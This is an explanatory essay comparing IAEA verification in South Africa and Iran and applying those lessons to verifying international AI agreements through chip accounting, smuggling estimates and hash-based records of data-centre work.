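On 26 February 1990 de Klerk ordered the devices dismantled. Over the next eighteen months workers took out the uranium, melted it and sent it back to the AEC. The last of it arrived on 6 September 1991, ten days before South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect. South Africa therefore listed the uranium in its initial report, as the agreement required, but did not mention that it had been inside bombs.

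An IAEA team then spent December 1991 to August 1992 checking whether the list was complete, and saw every place it asked to see. One was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a corrugated metal building there, which the team's hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test at the site. No test had taken place, but the range also had two shafts that South Africa had dug in the 1970s for nuclear tests.

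The team also found "no evidence" that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete. Later work supported the finding about the material. Yet the inspectors had visited the test site of a country that had recently owned six bombs, and their report did not mention a weapons program. Perricos said years afterwards that the agency would have had to raise the subject itself if de Klerk had not, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its one research reactor could need. He may be right, but in 1992 the agency published only an unexplained discrepancy in the plants' uranium accounts.

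### Fifteen years of production records

That discrepancy raised the most important question about South Africa, which was whether the highly enriched uranium in its stores was all that it had ever made. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so:

U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the enriched product + U-235 in the depleted waste

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.45% uranium-235, the plant must have made about 291 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. If the waste contains 0.475%, the plant made only about 264 kilograms. The difference, about 28 kilograms, contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. An error of 0.025 percentage points in measuring the waste can therefore hide a bomb's worth of uranium, or make an honest operator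 appear to be hiding it.

South Africa had measured its enriched uranium carefully but not its waste, because depleted uranium was worth very little. Inspectors therefore needed a second way to work out the total. Using hand calculators, they reconstructed the plant's history from its operating records, which covered which stages were running, what went in and came out, and, from 1980, how much electricity the plant used. The records showed, for example, that enrichment had stopped from August 1979 to July 1981 because of technical problems. The AEC also gave the inspectors technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process.

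Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many of its records since the mid-1970s. It allowed inspectors to take samples of the originals, and the FBI and agencies in other countries dated the paper and ink. They all reached the same result, according to PNNL. The inspector who led this work said he never doubted the papers, because after a while he recognised the habits of the people who had filled them in. His impression is weaker evidence than the ink, but fifteen years of shift logs would be harder to forge than one destruction certificate, because the logs have to agree with one another and with the electricity records.

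UNSCOM had few such logs for Iraq's anthrax, so its estimate of possible production stayed far above the declared figure. The IAEA did have them for South Africa, and by September 1993 they had led it to think it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as the country had declared. Ordinary measurement error could by then explain the remaining discrepancy in the waste.

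The discrepancy at the first plant had not disappeared. A second, larger plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations, had one too, which the inspectors left for later. South Africa had also refused to show the shipping documents for some imported uranium, because it wanted to keep the suppliers' names secret.

### Checked first, then burned

On 17 March 1993, De Klerk ordered officials to destroy the weapons documents, and they finished on 23 March. As in Iraq, the destruction was unilateral, but enough evidence survived for inspectors to test the government's account. They had a logbook of how workers built each weapon, handwritten lists of the parts removed, and some damaged parts that still carried identification numbers. Because South Africa wanted few outsiders to see the designs, Perricos took only one colleague, chosen partly because he could read Afrikaans. They spent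 about four days in a vault matching papers to parts. Inspectors also compared ARMSCOR's records of the highly enriched uranium it had received and returned with the AEC's separate accounts, and the two sets of figures matched.

South Africa never kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, or of how workers took apart the first demonstration device. The agency accepted the explanation that plant staff had regarded this uranium as ordinary metal, and reported no indication that substantial amounts were missing. UNMOVIC might have treated a similar gap in Iraq as an unresolved issue. The gap mattered less in South Africa because a bomb of this design needs highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could trace from the plant to storage.

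The agency also decided in advance what would count as destruction. The test shafts would count as useless once restoring them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones. A component would count as destroyed once rebuilding it would be no faster or cheaper than designing it again. South Africa filled the shafts with sand and concrete in July 1993 while inspectors watched. Iraq never got an agreed standard like this for its missing records.

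After checking the surviving papers, the inspectors wanted those destroyed too, because they could help someone build a bomb. According to Perricos, the inspectors trucked the records into the desert and burned them. The agency kept its own notes in the Director General's safe. Perricos admitted that inspectors can't guarantee that nobody made copies. But unlike Iraq's crews, the inspectors compared the records before destroying them and wrote down what they had found.

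South Africa also gave the agency a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace", which went beyond what its safeguards agreement required and what the later protocol would guarantee. By September 1993 inspectors had made 22 trips and carried out more than 150 inspections. They visited explosives ranges, facilities that the South Africans had not listed, and a disused coal mine where the first device had been stored. When they went to the Kalahari test site, the air force had the wrong coordinates and had to search for it from the air. The government then made its offer of access a standing invitation.

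The agency's 1993 finding covered only South Africa's former weapons program. The broader conclusion covers a whole country, and South Africa first received it for 2010, according to the Belfer Center. That was nineteen years after its safeguards agreement and seventeen after de Klerk's announcement. Part of the wait was unavoidable, since the additional protocol did not exist until 1997. But even after South Africa had given up its bombs, let inspectors in and adopted the protocol in September 2002, it spent eight more years under evaluation.

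### Iran: a file closed and reopened

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed its unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA then established that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years. Iran applied the additional protocol voluntarily from late 2003 until early 2006. For 2010, the year South Africa first received the broader conclusion, the IAEA said that Iran's declared nuclear material was in peaceful use but that it could not conclude that all nuclear material in Iran was.

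In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions, and in January 2016 it began applying the protocol again. Some of the deal's restrictions would end after eight years or as soon as the IAEA reached the broader conclusion, whichever came first. This was a more definite reward for satisfying inspectors than Iraq had ever had. The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, asked the agency to report to the Council immediately once it reached the conclusion.

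First the parties had to deal with the accusation that Iran had once worked on a bomb. In December 2015 the IAEA judged that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities after that. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills, and it had no credible indications of any after 2009. It also complained that Iran had altered a suspected explosives site at Parchin so much that inspectors could not examine it properly. The Board nevertheless closed the file that month. The agency had not obtained full answers, but it had reached a judgment, and the deal could hardly have gone ahead without one.

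In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian weapons papers from a warehouse in Tehran. Unlike South Africa, which burned its designs, Iran had kept its files and hidden them, which suggests that somebody wanted to preserve the knowledge. The papers and other information led inspectors to places that Iran had never declared. In 2019 and 2020 they found man-made uranium particles at three of them, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. At a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had demolished the buildings years earlier. Iran denied undeclared work and suggested sabotage. In 2023 the agency accepted a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan.

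The other three cases stayed open. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment, which the IAEA published on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency judged that the three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had not given technically credible explanations. It had no credible indications that such a program was continuing. But it could not tell whether the uranium once at Turquzabad had been used up, mixed into declared stocks or kept hidden, just as inspectors in Iraq could not fully account for its anthrax.

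Meanwhile Iran was making its present program harder to check. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran responded by exceeding the deal's limits. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and removed surveillance cameras in June 2022. The agency lost what it calls *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of what exists and where. Reinstalling the cameras does not restore that record. If inspectors don't know how many centrifuges a factory made during a two-year gap, they can't tell from a later count at declared plants whether some went elsewhere.

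### Where Iran stands in November 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has still not let inspectors into the plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

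After an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, Iran let inspectors into almost all of its undamaged facilities but sent no report on the bombed ones, the IAEA (2025) told its Board. The Board noted that older UN resolutions against Iran applied again from 28 September, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA (2026) stopped all inspections in the country that month and resumed them in June, but only at the Bushehr power station.

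In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). On 13 November the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Before the 2025 strikes it had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the agency's yardstick, about 42 kilograms of this would be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the whole stock would be enough for about ten. The agency has not been able to verify any of it for almost a year and a half, and some of it may be under rubble.

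Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because an accurate list of places and their contents could also serve as a list of targets, and even an Iran with nothing to hide might withhold it. If a guilty Iran would refuse access 95% of the time and an innocent one 80%, a refusal would raise a 30% suspicion only to about 34%. Refusal does more damage by preventing inspections whose clean results could lower suspicion, and the 440 kilograms existed whatever Iran now intends.

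### Which differences did the work

| | South Africa | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Fifteen years of production logs, opened to inspectors | Weapons archive hidden, gaps in production data since 2021 |
| Access | Any place on request | Wide from 2016 to 2021, then shrinking to one power station |
| Policy | Stopped enriching for weapons and dismantled the bombs before inspections began | Denied past weapons work and raised enrichment to 60% |
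| Motive | The regional threat was receding, and joining the treaty would ease isolation | Sanctions returned after the deal, and two wars followed |

Access alone did not settle whether anything undeclared remained. Inspectors had a good deal of access in Iran between 2016 and 2021, and used it to find uranium dust that Iran could not or would not explain. The access South Africa gave in 1992 didn't lead inspectors to its weapons program. Access became more useful after de Klerk disclosed the program, because inspectors then had an account to test.

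The production records probably did the most to satisfy the inspectors. Without them, the inspectors might have been left with a discrepancy of at least one bomb's worth of uranium. Extra visits could not have resolved it, because an empty building does not show how much a plant once produced. In Iran, no such records have explained the uranium at the undeclared sites.

South Africa had changed its policy and removed the stages of the pilot plant that made highly enriched uranium, so the total that inspectors were trying to establish no longer changed. It also had little left to protect, so it could be open. Iran went on enriching, and its accusers would have learned little about its intentions in 2025 from even a perfect account of what it did before 2003. Iran could fairly reply that it had accepted strict limits in 2015 and that the United States was the first to abandon them.

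Motive is harder to judge because nobody can inspect it. De Klerk said that South Africa no longer needed a deterrent after Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended. Sceptics suspected that the white government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to the majority government that would replace it. Either motive would have led the government to give up its weapons. Iran, after two wars, has a stronger reason than before to want a bomb. Its accusers know this and start out more suspicious, but motive does not help inspectors account for Iran's uranium.

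South Africa also admitted its program before anyone had proved it existed, whereas Iraq and Iran mostly made admissions after inspectors or informants had found something. That made South Africa's account easier to believe, even though it had not disclosed the program during the first eighteen months of its safeguards agreement. Perricos said the agency could assess South Africa's production only because the plant had kept far more records than the rules required. A state that kept records for only the required five years would have thrown away most of the logs the agency used to clear South Africa.

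## What would a state have to declare about its AI chips?

A state accused of running a secret training cluster could offer a list of every AI chip it has, with the model, serial number, owner, location, seller and date of purchase. AI chips should be easier to account for than uranium, since each has a serial number and only a few factories can make the advanced ones. In South Africa, inspectors had to use a plant's old operating logs to work out how much uranium it had enriched, because nobody had measured the waste properly.

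The parties would first have to agree which chips to declare. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, and leaves gaming cards and ordinary processors to later research. There is a fair argument for leaving out phones and home computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an estimate that training one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could recruit in secret. A run of 10^24 FLOP is at least a hundred times smaller, so by the same reasoning it would take 0.1% of the world's devices or less, which could still be millions of machines. The argument doesn't work for gaming cards, because one buyer could collect a warehouse full of them.

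### Balancing the count

The list is more convincing if it agrees with a material balance:

opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − failures and retirements = chips at declared sites

Suppose a state starts with 600,000 H100-equivalents, makes 50,000, imports 400,000, exports 30,000 and scraps 20,000. It should have 1,000,000. Inspectors visit the declared sites and count 980,000, so 20,000, or 2%, are missing.

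Inspectors can ask for the serial numbers of missing chips and trace each one from its last known owner, whereas with anthrax they had only an estimated quantity to ask about. Finding more chips than the records account for would also be a problem for the state, because it would mean that somebody acquired chips without recording them, and there may be other unrecorded chips that never reached a declared site.

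Small owners complicate the last term. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The missing 20,000 could therefore be held legally in 1,250 offices and university departments, with 16 in each. For its balance to add up, a state would have to register these chips too, even though no inspector monitors them.

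### Who holds the other copy

A guilty state would try to make its declared balance add up, and could do so by leaving chips out of the first three terms or exaggerating the next two. Each term therefore needs a matching record that somebody outside the state holds.

| Term | The state's record | Matching record | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Inventories and invoices | Sales ledgers of chip and server companies | Resale, smuggling, owners that have closed |
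| Chips made | Factory output and scrap logs | Packagers, memory makers, suppliers of chip-making machines | Good chips logged as defective, production runs nobody logged |
| Imports | Customs entries | The seller, and customs in the exporting country | False labels, shell companies |
| Exports | Customs entries and shipping papers | The buyer, and customs in the importing country | Chips that never leave, or that return |
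| Failures and retirements | Maintenance logs | Manufacturer's returns, recyclers, witnesses | Working chips logged as dead, dead ones thrown out unrecorded |
| Chips at declared sites | Site inventories | Inspectors' own count | The same chips shown at two sites |

Production records are the best of these because so few companies are involved. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. TSMC also dominates the packaging of processors with their memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Each chip model uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so the memory makers' shipments limit how many chips anyone could have finished. UNSCOM tried the same kind of reasoning with Iraq's growth medium, but the amount of medium needed to produce a litre of anthrax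 is not fixed.

The ceiling is loose because some chips come off the line defective, and a factory could hide good ones by reporting a higher failure rate than it had. Inspectors would have to watch the testing stage, where workers separate good chips from bad.

A state with its own chip industry can also make chips that appear in no foreign supplier's records. Iraq's home-built missiles posed the same problem, because nobody abroad could confirm how many there were. China is trying to reduce its reliance on foreign chip suppliers. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. If they succeed, foreign suppliers' records will cover less and less of what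 China has. An agreement could place inspectors in the factories. The stricter fallback in *How to Catch a GPU* is to halt production at any plant that inspectors can't track.

Sales records are a good guide to how many chips were sold but a weaker guide to who bought them. Huawei obtained over two million dies from TSMC through shell companies, according to CSIS and to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. (A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and some AI chips combine two.) TSMC could have counted every die correctly and still recorded the wrong customer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes smugglers using shell companies and relabelled shipments, and gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024.

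Outsiders can catch some chip smuggling by comparing records that the smuggler doesn't control. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to expose diverted shipments. American authorities have also secretly tracked some shipments to see whether they ended up in China (Nusca 2025, *Fortune*).

Outsiders can also check a chip balance by comparing the seller's deliveries with a count of the chips installed. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, describes Bloomberg reporting which suggests that a Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Chips in storage, in transit or at another site could also explain the gap.

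### Failed and scrapped chips

The term for failures and retirements will cause the most trouble for honest states. If, for illustration, 2% of a fleet of a million chips failed each year and the operators threw them out with other electronic waste, the state would be unable to account for 20,000 chips after one year. If it kept replacing them, the shortfall would reach about 100,000 after five years, even though nobody had hidden any chips.

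Iraq blew up missiles and only later tried to prove that it had. A state could easily avoid this problem with chips by documenting their destruction as it happens. An operator would record each chip's serial number, model and fault before it is crushed. Inspectors would watch the crushing in person or through a camera they control, and both the state and the inspectorate would keep the record. The parties should also agree beforehand on what counts as destroyed, as the IAEA did in South Africa. Somebody can repair a board with a broken power connector, so the standard would have to require damage to the silicon itself.

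Even if inspectors watch failed chips being crushed, a state could cheat by putting the serial numbers of good chips on junk. Inspectors can identify a working chip electronically, but they can identify a dead one only by its label. Sending failed chips back to the manufacturer would help, because its engineers could check them against their own production records. This would give the state an outside record of each failure without extra work, at least while the warranty lasts.

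A state would have to keep the file on each chip after the chip stops working. An accuser may ask in year nine about a batch that failed in year two, so the five-year minimum for nuclear records would be too short.

### Why the opening stock is the weakest term

From the day an agreement starts, inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Nobody tracked the chips made before then. They went to server assemblers, resellers, cloud companies and start-ups, some of which have since sold them or gone out of business. *How to Catch a GPU* says that inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joins, provided that no new chip escapes tracking afterwards. Most existing chips would enter the system through the state's first declaration, so that declaration has to be right.

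Smuggling makes the declaration harder to get right. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate comes from a simulation based on indictments and on reports of how many vendors were selling the chips inside China. One of the indictments accuses several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that redirected them to China. The companies that bought smuggled chips have good reasons to hide them, even from their own government. Beijing could therefore file an honest declaration that was hundreds of thousands of chips short, and an American inspector who found the undeclared chips would take them for a covert program.

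An error in the first count also carries into every later one, since each year's balance starts from the last year's closing count. If the state misses 20,000 chips at the start, even a decade of flawless tracking will not reveal them. But the problem shrinks over time because chips wear out, unlike uranium, which lasts practically for ever. If 5% of the missing chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 60% would still work after ten years.

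A state preparing its opening declaration can draw on more evidence than Iraq had. American companies sold much of China's legal stock of AI chips. IFP reported, for example, that three Chinese companies had ordered over 1.3 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, for more than $16 billion. Nvidia would know how many it delivered.

The high price of AI chips also helps an innocent state account for them. The MIRI draft puts the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 20,000 would be worth some $625 million. Companies insure equipment that expensive, borrow against it and depreciate it in their accounts, and the state could ask them for those records. Missing records would look bad for recent purchases but would mean very little for ten-year-old chips that had been written off as worthless.

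### What the best public count covers

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips. The closest thing is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates how the world's AI computing power is divided among companies. *How to Catch a GPU* uses its figures. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million (78%) to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to "other" owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

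Those "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare owners. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million, since each does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, a short and imprecise format, and uses 16-bit speed for chips that can't work in 8 bits. The MIRI draft treaty's unit, 989 trillion FLOP per second, is the H100's 16-bit speed and half its 8-bit speed. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would therefore count as half a unit for Epoch and a whole one under the treaty. Two honest parties could count the same hardware and differ by hundreds of thousands of "chips", so a declaration should list physical chips by model and leave the conversion for afterwards.

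The total also goes out of date quickly. In January 2026 Epoch put global capacity at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 20.2 million figure comes from a later version of the data, and the present stock must be larger still.

"Traced" means less here than it would in an inspection. Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia chips the biggest buyers own, starting from Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result against what each company spent on equipment. This gives a reasonable picture of who owns what, but it can't tell an inspector which chips a company has or where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that Epoch had identified the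 facilities that hold only 15% of the 20.2 million.

Chips can be untraced without being hidden. The "other" owners include every buyer that is not a cloud giant, a leading AI developer or a Chinese company. A university that bought 500 chips through a reseller and lists them on its website would be in this group if no analyst had looked it up. Epoch also records a sale when the maker delivers the hardware, often to a server assembler, so some chips in the count may not have reached their final owner.

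The count can also be too low. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. They were presumably sold legally first, so many of them may be counted as traced but listed under their first buyer. The count leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock and the chips that Epoch AI says Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. Its coverage is weaker before 2023, the period a state would find hardest to document in an opening declaration.

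The United States could compile most of its declaration from the asset registers of five companies, though some of their hardware is abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China would find its declaration harder to compile, even if it were equally honest, because more of its chips came through intermediaries.

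### What the missing 2% could do

Return to the state with a million H100-equivalents and 20,000 it can't document. Take 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, and assume a training run gets 40% of that in practice. Together the missing chips would perform

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

and would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 14 days. The table shows the same sum for other limits, along with the number of chips that could reach each limit in a year.

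| Limit on a training run | Time for 20,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Share of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours | 79 | 0.008% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 14 days | 790 | 0.08% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 7,900 | 0.8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4 years | 79,000 | 7.9% |

A 2% gap hardly matters under a limit of 10^27, at least over a year or two, but it is enormous under a limit of 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, sets the lower limit. It would prohibit any larger training run and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To show from its chip records alone that it could not have broken the ban within a year, the state would have to account for all but 79 chips in a million. No company or ministry keeps records that accurate, and only about 240 high-end gaming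 cards could match those 79 chips, if somebody could link them efficiently.

The 16-chip rule doesn't close the gap completely. At 40% use, a legal group of 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is probably slow enough, but it would pass 10^22, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in 18 days. The draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, as *How to Catch a GPU* notes in its comparison of proposals, and the same 16 chips could reach that limit in six months. The drafters don't rely on the accounts alone, and would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies look for existing chips using company reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

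These times all assume that the 20,000 missing chips exist, still work and are in one place. If they are a few dead chips from each of a thousand sites, spread over six years, no one can train anything with them. If they are one consignment of new chips sold to a company that has since vanished, an accuser should be much more worried. Inspectors should ask for the model, age and last owner of each missing chip before arguing about the total. A clever cheat would take a few chips from many sites, so scattered losses are reassuring but don't rule out a covert program.

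The gap by itself may barely change suspicion, because poor early records would give many innocent states one too. The 2% mostly determines how large a covert program an accuser can still imagine.

### Plan A and the last 1.5%

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, accepts a much larger remainder of unaccounted-for chips than MIRI's limits would allow. It recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move both into data centres that each side can audit.

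*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the project's writing, reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. He argues that most are in data centres too large to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Epoch's public count falls well short of this, with a million of 20.2 million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for. But Epoch works from published estimates, and the two governments would have the companies' own ledgers.

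The 98.5% figure comes from the project's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the comments under the project's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*. The supplement assumes that the United States and China are equally competent, and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% interval, so the project sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. Since 1.4% is the top of the interval, 98.5% looks like the cautious end of the estimate. In the follow-up post, the project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

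Smuggling gives a rough check on these numbers. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled chips, which is about 3% of the 20.2 million and twice what would go untracked under Plan A. But those smugglers were evading one government's export rules, often through countries with little interest in enforcing them. Under Plan A, both the United States and China would have inspectors in the factories, though the estimate of untracked chips also has to cover any that either side diverted beforehand.

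At 40% use, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 28 minutes and 10^27 in 19 days. Plan A can tolerate this because it compares a hidden project with the rest of the world. In one branch of its scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and the world has some 200 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project behind Plan A calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. By then the openly monitored projects are supposed to be far ahead.

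The same reader doubted that 1.5 million H100-equivalents was few enough to be safe. By one common estimate, a human brain does about one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second, so a covert project could do as much raw arithmetic as more than a million brains. A member of the project answered that algorithms leak to covert projects but computing power doesn't, which is why Plan A lets the open projects grow by adding chips and tightly restricts new algorithms. That is reasonable as long as the restrictions hold, but a covert project would have no reason to obey them, and its researchers could rediscover what others had agreed not to publish.

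An innocent China would do much better under Plan A than under the MIRI draft, because it could leave 1% of its chips unexplained without giving anyone a reason to leave the agreement. It still could not show that it had hidden no chips, because an American analyst who accepted the supplement's estimate would expect a guilty China to pass the same audit while hiding perhaps a million.

The number of missing chips that could be tolerated would also shrink over time. Astral Codex Ten warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, so an AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only university equipment. A gap of 20,000 chips that seemed acceptable in the first year of an agreement could look dangerous in the tenth. The accuser would then want to re-examine the opening inventory, when many of the companies that supplied it no longer exist.

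## What records would show what its data centres were used for?

Counting chips shows where they are, but not what they are used for. A data centre could answer customers' questions all day and train a forbidden model at night, and an inspector reading serial numbers would get the same count as if it had only answered questions.

A state accused of running a covert program needs evidence about work its computers finished months or years ago. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates two tasks: checking that declared work happened as the state described it, and checking that the same chips did no other large-scale work. Records kept from the start can help verify the declared work. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier also needs an independent measure of how busy the chips were.

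### Depositing a fingerprint

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes how two governments that deeply distrust each other could keep such records. MIRI is the institute that also drafted the 16-chip rule.

The method relies on a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same string, but changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to reconstruct a long file from its hash. A state can therefore give a verifier the hash of a record without revealing the record, and can't alter the record afterwards without the verifier noticing.

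Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre.

1. A network tap, a device on the cable into a group of AI servers, copies everything that passes, including the question and the answer.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each block of traffic, adds a digital signature showing which device produced it, and sends only the signed hashes out of the building. Both governments store them and note when they arrived.
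3. The state keeps the full traffic, along with a log of what each stretch of it was. It also recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the state to open the records behind them.
5. The state feeds those records into isolated computers inside its own data centre. There are at least three: one that the state trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each checks that the record still matches its hash, re-runs the work and compares the results.
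6. If the computers agree, they release a minimal verdict, such as a list of the hashes they checked. If they find a violation, they can identify the suspicious hashes without revealing what the records contain.

The machine that re-runs the work receives the inputs but not the answer the state claimed, so even if someone had tampered with it, it could not simply copy that answer. For training, the verifier would re-run short stretches between two saved copies of the model, because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original.

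Re-running a computation to check it is difficult because AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya proposes that the state log the details that affect rounding, such as the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

### What this would have done for Iraq

With deposited hashes, the verifier would already know when each record existed, so nobody would have to date paper and ink, as agencies did for South Africa's enrichment logs. A state could not invent a convincing history after being accused, and an innocent state could prove that its records predated the accusation.

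The state would also have less reason to hide its records, as Iraq did with its missile fuel papers, or to burn them, as South Africa did with its bomb designs. A hash gives nothing away, and the record behind it stays in the state's own building even during a challenge. (Protecting secrets while foreign inspectors walk around the site is a separate problem.)

However, a hash proves only that a record is old and unaltered, so a state could deposit a false log on the first day. The main protection against this is to re-run the work. Weapons inspectors could never do that, because nobody can repeat what a fermenter at Al Hakam did in 1990, but a computer given the same model, inputs and settings should produce the same output years later.

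The method also doesn't cover work done before the taps were running. A state accused of training a model the year before the agreement began would have to rely on whatever files its companies had kept, much as Iraq did.

### How many records to open

The verifier doesn't need to open many records. If a fraction f of them is false, one randomly chosen record has a probability of 1 − f of being sound, so the chance that n random checks all miss the false ones is:

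chance of missing = (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of missing all the false ones. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million.

On the assumptions used earlier for missing chips, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Suppose each record covers an equal amount of work, the state hid one forbidden run among the records under a false description, and checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

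| Size of the hidden run | Share of the year's records | Chance that 300 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | 79% | About 3,800 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% | 9% | About 380 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8% | Under one in a billion | 37 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79% | Under one in a billion | 2 |

An accuser who began with a 30% suspicion of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP should lower it to 3.8% after 300 clean checks. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, the same checks would lower it only to about 25%. A low cap needs more checks, but 3,800 a year is still realistic, unlike the near-perfect chip accounts that such a cap would require.

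The verifier must choose which records to check only after receiving the hashes, and the state must not be able to predict the choice. A state that cheats then has to pass every check to avoid being caught.

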